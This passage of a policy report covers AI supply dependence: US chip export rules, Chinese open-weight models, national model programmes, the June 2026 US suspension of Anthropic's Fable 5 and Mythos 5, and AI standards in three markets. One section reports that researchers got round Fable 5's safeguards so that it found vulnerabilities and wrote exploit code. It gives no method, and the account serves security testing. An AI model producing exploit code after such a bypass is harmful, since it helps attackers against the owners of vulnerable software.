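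Malaysia's business therefore depended on American chips and, to a large extent, on Chinese tenants. Huawei's chips were an alternative, but Malaysia could hardly use them. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. Within a week a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Ascend units, and a day later her office withdrew the statement. The government said the project was not its own. In July it began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. Meanwhile the mobile operator U Mobile chose Huawei and ZTE to build the country's second 5G network.

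Like the Emirates, Malaysia kept Chinese suppliers in telecoms but yielded to American pressure on chips. Huawei's limited output made the decision easier, because 3,000 units could not have replaced the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that Malaysia's planned data centres would need.

### The rules in December 2026

The US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote rental of advanced chips on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a week earlier had increased concern about Chinese use of chips in Southeast Asia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later.

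| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule of 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that need a licence for advanced chips | All, with an exemption for 18 allies | About 40 as before, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Country caps | About 50,000 H100s each to the end of 2027 | None |
| Renting computing power to Chinese companies | Prohibited or restricted through licence conditions | Needs a licence above 12 million TPP, in any country |
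| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | No standing control |
| American companies building abroad | Limits on the share of computing power in each place | Exempt from the licence in the five added countries if the exporter reports the sale |

The rental threshold equals about 750 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt, so Chinese companies' larger leases exceed it many times over. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. This exemption may protect part of ByteDance's business, but not the training of its models. Operators that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

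BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. It now maintains that the rule always covered chips in a foreign data centre whose main remote user was Chinese. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the agency advises companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. A Malaysian operator that followed the rules as enforced may now have three years of violations to account for.

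The exemption for American companies matters as much as the licence requirement. Oracle can still send chips to its own data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while YTL needs one. The Emirates has separate terms: exporters need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list. This makes access simpler for companies already in the Gulf bargains and leaves newcomers dependent on Washington's approval. The caps are gone, but both rules favour American owners and local companies that Washington has vetted.

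A country that designs its own chips only partly escapes American export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) finds that the new rule keeps the part of the Diffusion Rule that puts advanced chips made with American technology under American jurisdiction, whatever their destination. The new rule also makes it harder for contract factories to produce advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved. According to Holland & Knight, designers from some friendly countries, including Israel, no longer qualify automatically.

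BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions and a lower export-control status. A few days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Trump still defends sales of less advanced chips to China, which he called "a good thing, not a bad thing" on the day of the announcement.

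### What the United States cannot make for itself

American companies design nearly all the chips in these disputes but need other countries to produce them. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Blackwell chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona. The wafer then had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins processors to their memory.

Washington has used tariffs to bring more chipmaking home. In September 2025, Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, and Taiwan's vice-premier refused. Under a trade agreement in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. That month Lutnick also told memory makers to build in America or face a 100 percent tariff, a threat mainly to Samsung and SK Hynix. But the chip tariff imposed that week exempts American data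 centres and start-ups, according to Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026). Taxing those imports would have raised costs for the companies that the American lead in AI depends on.

New factories in Arizona would still depend on foreign suppliers because they need ASML's machines. These machines contain lasers and magnets made with rare earths, which come mostly from China.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some American car production stopped within weeks for lack of magnets. The two governments reached a truce in June, and Washington lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. Lutnick said that allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again was part of the same bargain. The Chinese controls therefore loosened American chip policy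 within about three months, which no ally of the United States had managed to do.

On 9 October Beijing went further, with rules modelled on the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. Beijing would review case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. If applied strictly, the rules would have given Chinese officials a say over the supply of parts to ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix, and through them to Nvidia.

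Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, and Washington did the same with a new rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Beijing kept the April licence requirements, so American manufacturers still needed Chinese permits for the magnets, much as Samsung needs American permits for its tools in Xi'an.

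## Foreign models, national models and the withdrawal of June 2026

A government can stop a chip shipment at the border, but it can withdraw a model only if the model runs on computers within that government's reach. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in two ways on 20 January 2025. People could use it through the company's app and website, which ran on DeepSeek's own servers, or download the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use and modification.

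### The DeepSeek app and the DeepSeek weights

R1 has 671 billion parameters. At about one byte each, they make a file of roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. A ministry with such a server can copy the file, disconnect the machine from the internet and use the model until the hardware wears out. DeepSeek cannot reach the copy. Beijing could order the company to take down the original, but other people would still have copies to share.

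Using the app, by contrast, meant sending questions to China, where DeepSeek stored the data and the authorities could demand it. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days, at the end of January 2025. Taiwan then barred it from government agencies, and Australia barred it from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. The Czech Republic barred the app from its public administration in July. None of these measures covered the weights, so an Australian or Korean company could still run R1 on its own machines.

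India distinguished most sharply between the two. It had banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020, but ten days after R1's release, technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that India would host the model on Indian servers. Microsoft and Amazon had also added R1 to their cloud services by the end of January.

The bans are weak evidence of how much governments would give up to avoid a Chinese supplier, because they covered one free app among many, in most cases only on official devices. Removing Huawei's equipment, by contrast, takes operators years. A model whose weights run domestically still keeps whatever its developer trained into it, including its answers about Taiwan, and it improves only if the owner adapts it or downloads a newer version.

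### National models and the layers that stay foreign

Some governments funded their own developers so that they could train models. South Korea did this through a competition. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate some at regular reviews. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. The ministry ruled that Naver had broken its independence requirement by using a component of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to process images. Naver could have kept using that component whatever Alibaba or Beijing did later, so the ministry was protecting Korea's ability to train models more than its security of supply.

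The largest model in that first round, from SK Telecom, had 519 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Brookings notes that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, but does not consider them equal to the best American and Chinese systems. The teams train on Nvidia processors, which remain subject to American export law, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with over 260,000 more.

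Japan's Noetra, whose backers include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, focuses less on chatbots than on models for robots, factories, transport and health care. In these fields, Japanese companies hold operating data that American and Chinese developers cannot easily get. Companies can help train a shared model while keeping their raw data in their plants, which makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. Noetra's planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips remains exposed to American jurisdiction, so Washington could delay it or its eventual replacement, but could not take away the factory data or a finished model.

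France's Mistral has no comparable store of industrial data, but it has the backing of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and became Mistral's largest shareholder. Mistral has since begun to run other developers' models for customers and to sell computing capacity in Europe. This makes it less dependent on the success of its own models, but every data centre it adds needs more Nvidia hardware.

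Saudi Arabia's Humain built on a Chinese open-weight model while ordering chips from the American company Nvidia. A cutoff would affect it mainly through the chips, since it holds a copy of the model. It could still have to choose between the two if Washington made chip licences depend on which model the customer uses, much as the Gulf companies have already had to give up Huawei's hardware.

| Project | What the country provides | What stays foreign | What a foreign government could stop |
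|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's competition | Models, data, memory | Nvidia processors | New processors |
| Noetra, Japan | Models, factory data, robotics | Nvidia processors | New processors |
| Mistral, France | Models, hosting in Europe | Nvidia processors; some finance and customers through Microsoft | New processors; Microsoft's business |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Data centres, adaptation of the model | Nvidia processors; the Chinese base model | New processors; later versions of the base model |

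All four can keep running the models they already have. Customers who rented the strongest American models could not do so in June 2026.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. About 200 companies had access to Mythos models through the programme at the time, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

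Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

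The letter was aimed at foreigners, but it shut out Americans too, for practical reasons:

1. Anthropic needed a licence before it could export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person. That covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees.
2. The requirement took effect at once.
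3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a French engineer in Chicago also counted as foreign.
4. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's view that the finding was narrow and involved only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

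Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the directive cut allies off from a model without depriving attackers of the ability that had alarmed Washington.

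### A new use of export law

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which it can send without public consultation to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. BIS had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why applying one to a model was new. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, or access through the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export unless the customer received the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

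The legal grounds also fitted the order badly. Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a hospital in Manchester. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Fable 5's customers receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that providing answers is enough to count as a release, because a rival can train its own model on millions of them, a practice known as distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing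 because the rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

Rozenshtein considers the legal theory more plausible. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. But the letter applied to the models as a whole, not to particular answers. A control limited to the weights would have had a stronger legal basis, but it would not have covered ordinary customers, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault.

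Members of Congress discussed the use of export controls in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce ended the restriction a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the case.

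### The exemption and the restoration

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted a list of "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to the letter as quoted by Reddie (2026). A French citizen working for one of the partners could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while organisations in France could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

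OpenAI announced on the same day that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models are released to the public and which only to approved users. OpenAI complied without a published legal order, so foreign governments had no rule to read or challenge.

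Commerce lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that the restrictions lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, but was still working with the government to extend access to the programme's other members, including those abroad.

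Normal safeguards against a supplier's failure would not have helped a foreign customer. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the law required the withdrawal, so Anthropic could not fix the problem, and that customers' contracts usually gave them no remedy. They also report that some businesses had their work interrupted. The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could return to older Anthropic models or use OpenAI's. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would do much more harm.

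### Reactions in Europe

The European Commission asked that emergency measures not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). The Commission had used almost the same words against the Diffusion Rule 17 months earlier.

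The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was hosting the G7 summit in Évian that week. He welcomed Washington's recognition that advanced models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist" and warned that American companies could lose value if access to their products was switched on and off, as Newsday (2026) reported. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he was also exploring access for Europe through trusted partners.

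Politicians elsewhere mostly drew the second conclusion. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, though European researchers disagreed about whether money could close the gap. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint effort on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe could not build a competitor to Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts and credible trade threats.

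The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the shutdown as a step towards making such cutoffs normal. Christakis objects in *The Anthropic episode* that it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and may have reflected a real security concern, even if the response was excessive. The record supports him on motive, since the order covered all foreigners and the talks that ended it were between Washington and Anthropic, mainly about safeguards, with no demand on European governments. But allies received no notice or exemption, and American organisations regained access first. A government planning for another cutoff therefore has to consider what Washington can do, whatever its reasons were this time.

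Europe's actions were milder than its words. The EU's technology sovereignty package, which targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, was not a response to the shutdown, because it dates from 3 June. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings notes that the public commitment had fallen since early 2025. Before the end of June the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, although France had at first opposed the EU's participation.

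A few months is too short a time to judge the long-term effect. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the shutdown with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of civilian GPS until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, an ally, never lost the service but still built Galileo, which began offering initial services in 2016. The comparison is limited because a navigation system remains useful for decades, while a European copy of Fable 5 would be out of date within a year or so.

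### How much use moved to Chinese models

The best public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, an American platform that passes customers' requests to models from many developers and counts the tokens they use. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported OpenRouter's figures for the week to 15 June, which included the first three days of the shutdown. Total use rose from 44.6 trillion to 47.1 trillion tokens. The three most popular models were all Chinese and together handled 27 percent of the total: DeepSeek V4 Flash with 4.63 trillion, MiniMax M3 with 4.13 trillion and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with 3.8 trillion. Anthropic was the only American company with a model in the top five.

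Fable 5's withdrawal can hardly explain a lead of that size, since the model had been available for only three days. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* links the shutdown to a rise in Chinese models' share of tokens used by American companies on OpenRouter, from about 11 percent before February to a weekly share of over 30 percent, with a peak of 46 percent. But that starting point is four months before the directive, so comparing the weeks just before and after 12 June would be a fairer test.

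Price is at least as good an explanation. Leading Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less per token than their American equivalents, according to AI Central, and several American developers were changing their flat-rate subscription plans at the time. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the shutdown and expected to save millions of dollars. The directive may have prompted companies like Lindy to switch when doing so already made financial sense.

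Token counts also overstate American developers' commercial losses. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Customers were sending low-value, repetitive work to Chinese models and still paying for American ones when quality mattered.

OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market. They omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which understates the use of American models, and companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, which understates the use of Chinese models. They also do not show what governments did. The data support a large shift towards Chinese models in 2026, but only a small, unmeasured part of it can be attributed to the directive.

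### Whether Beijing could withdraw its models

CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies transatlantic policy, says open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly switch them off. That is true of versions people have already downloaded. But there were reports in 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models, and it could apply them to every version developers have not yet published.

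Beijing would need only a small legal change to restrict exports of Chinese models. Since August 2023, developers that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their models. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could extend these rules with a few additions covering who receives a finished model and whether its weights may leave the country. China took a similar step with software in August 2020, when it added content recommendation technology to the list of items that need an export licence. That gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's American business.

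Beijing would lose something by using this power, because free models give Chinese developers foreign users they lack the chips to serve themselves, and support China's claim to share AI more openly than the United States does. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might still use it if Chinese models were used in attacks on Chinese interests. Companies could also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, quoted by The Decoder, warned that nobody should count on them to continue.

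A halt in new releases would hurt users gradually. A town hall that uses AI to translate letters could keep using its downloaded model for years, but a bank that uses AI to find weaknesses in its network would be worse off within months, because attackers might have newer models. Chinese open-weight models therefore protect a government well against a short interruption of American supply, like the one in June, but much less well against a long halt in which both countries stop releasing their best models.

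### Distillation

DeepSeek has openly used distillation on its own work, training smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. The dispute is over developers that train on the output of a rival's closed model without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done so, and Anthropic has since made similar accusations. By autumn 2026 American officials were accusing China of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale. Beijing rejects the charge and accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026).

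How much distillation from American models contributes to Chinese models matters to governments that use the Chinese models as a fallback. If it contributes a lot, American companies could slow the development of Chinese models by restricting access to their own, so the two supplies are not independent. If it contributes little, restricting foreign access to American models would hurt allies without slowing China much. Public evidence does not show which is the case, because the American companies making the accusations of distillation hold the records of who sent which questions.

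The dispute could also hurt allies directly. Distillation is the best argument the Commerce Department has for treating a model's answer as an export. The stronger that argument looks, the more easily Washington can justify restricting ordinary customers in Paris or Seoul to stop distillation by a laboratory in Hangzhou.

### Chinese models on American chips

Because China is short of advanced chips, much of the use of its models in the rest of the world runs on American hardware. Bresnick and two colleagues (2026) find in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia publishes resources that help companies run Chinese models on its chips. Data centres that Washington helps American companies build in Latin America, the Gulf and Southeast Asia add to the places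 where those models can run.

Some of the money returns to China. Moonshot requires companies that offer Kimi K3 and have annual sales above $20 million to negotiate terms with it. The American rental rule of November 2026 does little to stop this, because the companies that rent or own the chips are not Chinese.

American companies disagree about whether Washington should intervene. On 22 July, 179 start-ups asked the White House to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models, and two days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared an open letter defending open-weight development, which Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity had also signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for tighter restrictions, arguing that Chinese models could give China military superiority or help people carry out biological and cyber attacks. These positions match the companies' commercial interests, since Nvidia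 sells chips whichever model runs on them, start-ups want cheap models, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers. Amodei's security argument does not depend on that competition, however.

For a customer in a third country, the choice of where to run a Chinese model therefore matters about as much as the choice of model.

| How the customer runs a Chinese model | What Beijing could stop | What Washington could stop |
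|---|---|---|
| On the Chinese developer's servers | The service, at once | Little directly |
| On an American company's cloud | Later versions | The service, by an order to the cloud company |
| On its own Nvidia chips | Later versions | New chips |
| On its own Huawei chips | Later versions and new chips | Little directly, though BIS has warned that using Huawei's AI chips may break American law |

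An order to an American cloud company might face the same legal challenge as the Anthropic directive, but customers would lose the service while the courts considered it. A European company that moved from Fable 5 to DeepSeek on Amazon's servers in June 2026 gained a cheaper model that it could later run elsewhere, but until it did, it still depended on Amazon, which had to obey the US government.

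## Technical standards and certification, 2023 to 2026

A developer that owns its chips and its model still has to meet each market's rules before it can sell there, and technical standards determine how much work that takes. A standards body cannot cut a country off the way a chip maker can, because anyone can buy a standard and follow it for years. Dependence comes instead from the laws, auditors and contracts that use the standard.

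### How a standard creates dependence

Since 1985, European Union product laws have set general requirements, such as having a quality management system, and left private standards bodies to write the detail. A company that follows the resulting standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but few will, because they would have to convince the regulator that it is good enough when they could buy the standard instead.

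CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write the AI standards, and the European Commission decides whether they have legal effect. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials check each standard against the AI Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. An international standard without that listing may help a company organise its work but gives no legal protection in Europe.

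National standards bodies send the experts who draft the standards, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission on 27 November for more openness in this work. An earlier Ombudsman document shows that the underlying complaint concerned the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21, their joint AI committee.

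Once a regulator accepts a standard, auditors train in it, companies organize their records around it, and buyers write it into contracts. A government that later prefers another standard has to persuade all of them to switch. CEN's members must also publish every European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Britain's standards body, BSI, is still a member, so it published the first AI Act standard in July 2026, as BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) explains. Britain can vote on the standard but no longer on EU laws such as the AI Act. British companies still need the standard if they place AI systems on the EU market.

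### Who writes the AI standards

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. Each participating country has one vote, so Singapore formally has as much say as the United States or China, although the American standards institute runs the secretariat. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including responsibilities, risk assessment and record-keeping. Auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the safety of any model.

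In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. The standards were to cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The bodies missed the deadline. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the committee's size, its limited resources, and requirements in the Act that no international standard covered. Europe could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, because it largely lets a company choose its own objectives, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people.

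In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft which passed its public consultation could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and promises to address consultation comments in the next version. Companies would therefore work from a text with known objections unresolved. The law firm CMS reports that the bodies also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

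The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on quality management. Standards for most of the other high-risk requirements are still to come.

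The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly due to late standards. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

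Nothing comparable exists yet for general-purpose models. Developers can sign a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that the code cannot give a presumption of conformity. Its detailed safety measures bind only the companies that sign.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary, and the framework takes some of its vocabulary from ISO and IEC. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.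 A month later the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the framework. Countries that had built on the framework then had to decide whether to adopt the changes.

China combines standards with the registration of public AI services. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote a test for applicants in 2024. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. In the 2024 text, the committee also told companies that build on someone else's model to use one that the authorities had registered. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in November 2025. It is officially only recommended, but a developer that ignores it will struggle to pass the security assessment.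 A compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

China also works through ISO. In 2024 its ministries set targets of developing more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and taking part in more than 20 international ones. It can now also promote AI standards through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body founded in July 2026.

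### One developer in three markets

Suppose a South Korean company has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell two products, a public chatbot and a tool that ranks job applicants. In December 2026 it faces these main requirements.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | No federal certificate | Security assessment and registration before the public can use it |
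| Extra duties for large models | Above 10^25 operations: adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents | In California, above 10^26 operations: large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | None tied to training computation |
| The chatbot | Tell users that it is AI; mark its output so that software can detect it | Depends on the state | Block prohibited content; add visible labels and hidden marks |
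| The hiring tool | From December 2027: risk management, human oversight, quality management and a conformity assessment | In New York City, employers need an independent bias audit every year | Applicants can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means |
| Main standards | EN 18286; others in preparation | NIST's framework, voluntary | GB/T 45654 and the labelling standard |

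The American column is the shortest, but it leaves out informal pressure like the pressure that led OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The company's model is below California's threshold, so most of its American obligations come from customers and local laws.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can reuse some of that work to comply with the AI Act, using a mapping described in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). For a company without such a system, a 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. These costs are mostly fixed, so they fall hardest on small developers. The same bill would be about 50 times as large a share of Mistral's revenue as of OpenAI's.

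Duplication happens even inside the EU. A medical device that contains AI must satisfy both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. The final text of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to request standards that cover both sets of rules, so that companies do not have to repeat tests and paperwork.

Researchers disagree about how far one market's rules spread to others. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI developers can comply with each market's rules separately. When Europe's data protection law took effect, companies rebuilt their databases and then had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that signatories will apply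 them worldwide because making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

The Korean company's case supports both arguments. Its European file on the hiring tool adds little to its costs elsewhere, while any change it makes to the model after adversarial testing will probably reach every customer. Neither argument holds for China, where the rules cover what the chatbot may say about politics. The company would need a separately filtered version for China or a Chinese partner. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba as its partner for AI features on iPhones in China.

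Washington made the Gulf states choose between American chips and Huawei's, but standards do not force such a choice because a developer can hold a certificate for each market. That could change if American export packages, which include security measures as well as chips and models, begin to exclude products that meet Chinese standards.

### How four Asian states spread their reliance

Singapore has tried hardest to spare companies duplicate work. Its government released AI Verify, a testing framework with software tools, in 2022. In October 2023 it published a "crosswalk" with NIST, a table that matches each item in AI Verify to its nearest equivalent in the American framework, and it later did the same for ISO/IEC 42001. A Singaporean company that has used AI Verify can see how much of the American or international framework it has already covered.

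A crosswalk is easy to make because it commits nobody. No American or European authority has to accept an AI Verify result, and the table goes out of date when either framework changes. Singapore also gives up nothing to keep a fallback, so this is not hedging as Kuik, and Lim and Cooper, define it. The crosswalk lowers Singaporean companies' costs of meeting the standards they are most likely to need.

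Tran argues that because nobody can fully explain how large models reach their answers, trust shifts to whoever certifies, audits and documents them. Drug regulation developed in a similar way, with regulators approving medicines based on trials even when they do not know exactly how the medicines work. Because Washington and Beijing cannot readily check each other's claims, Tran expects capable states between them, including Singapore, South Korea and India, to gain influence as certifiers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly sees bargaining power in "functional equivalence", where countries use different rules to reach equally good results and act together.

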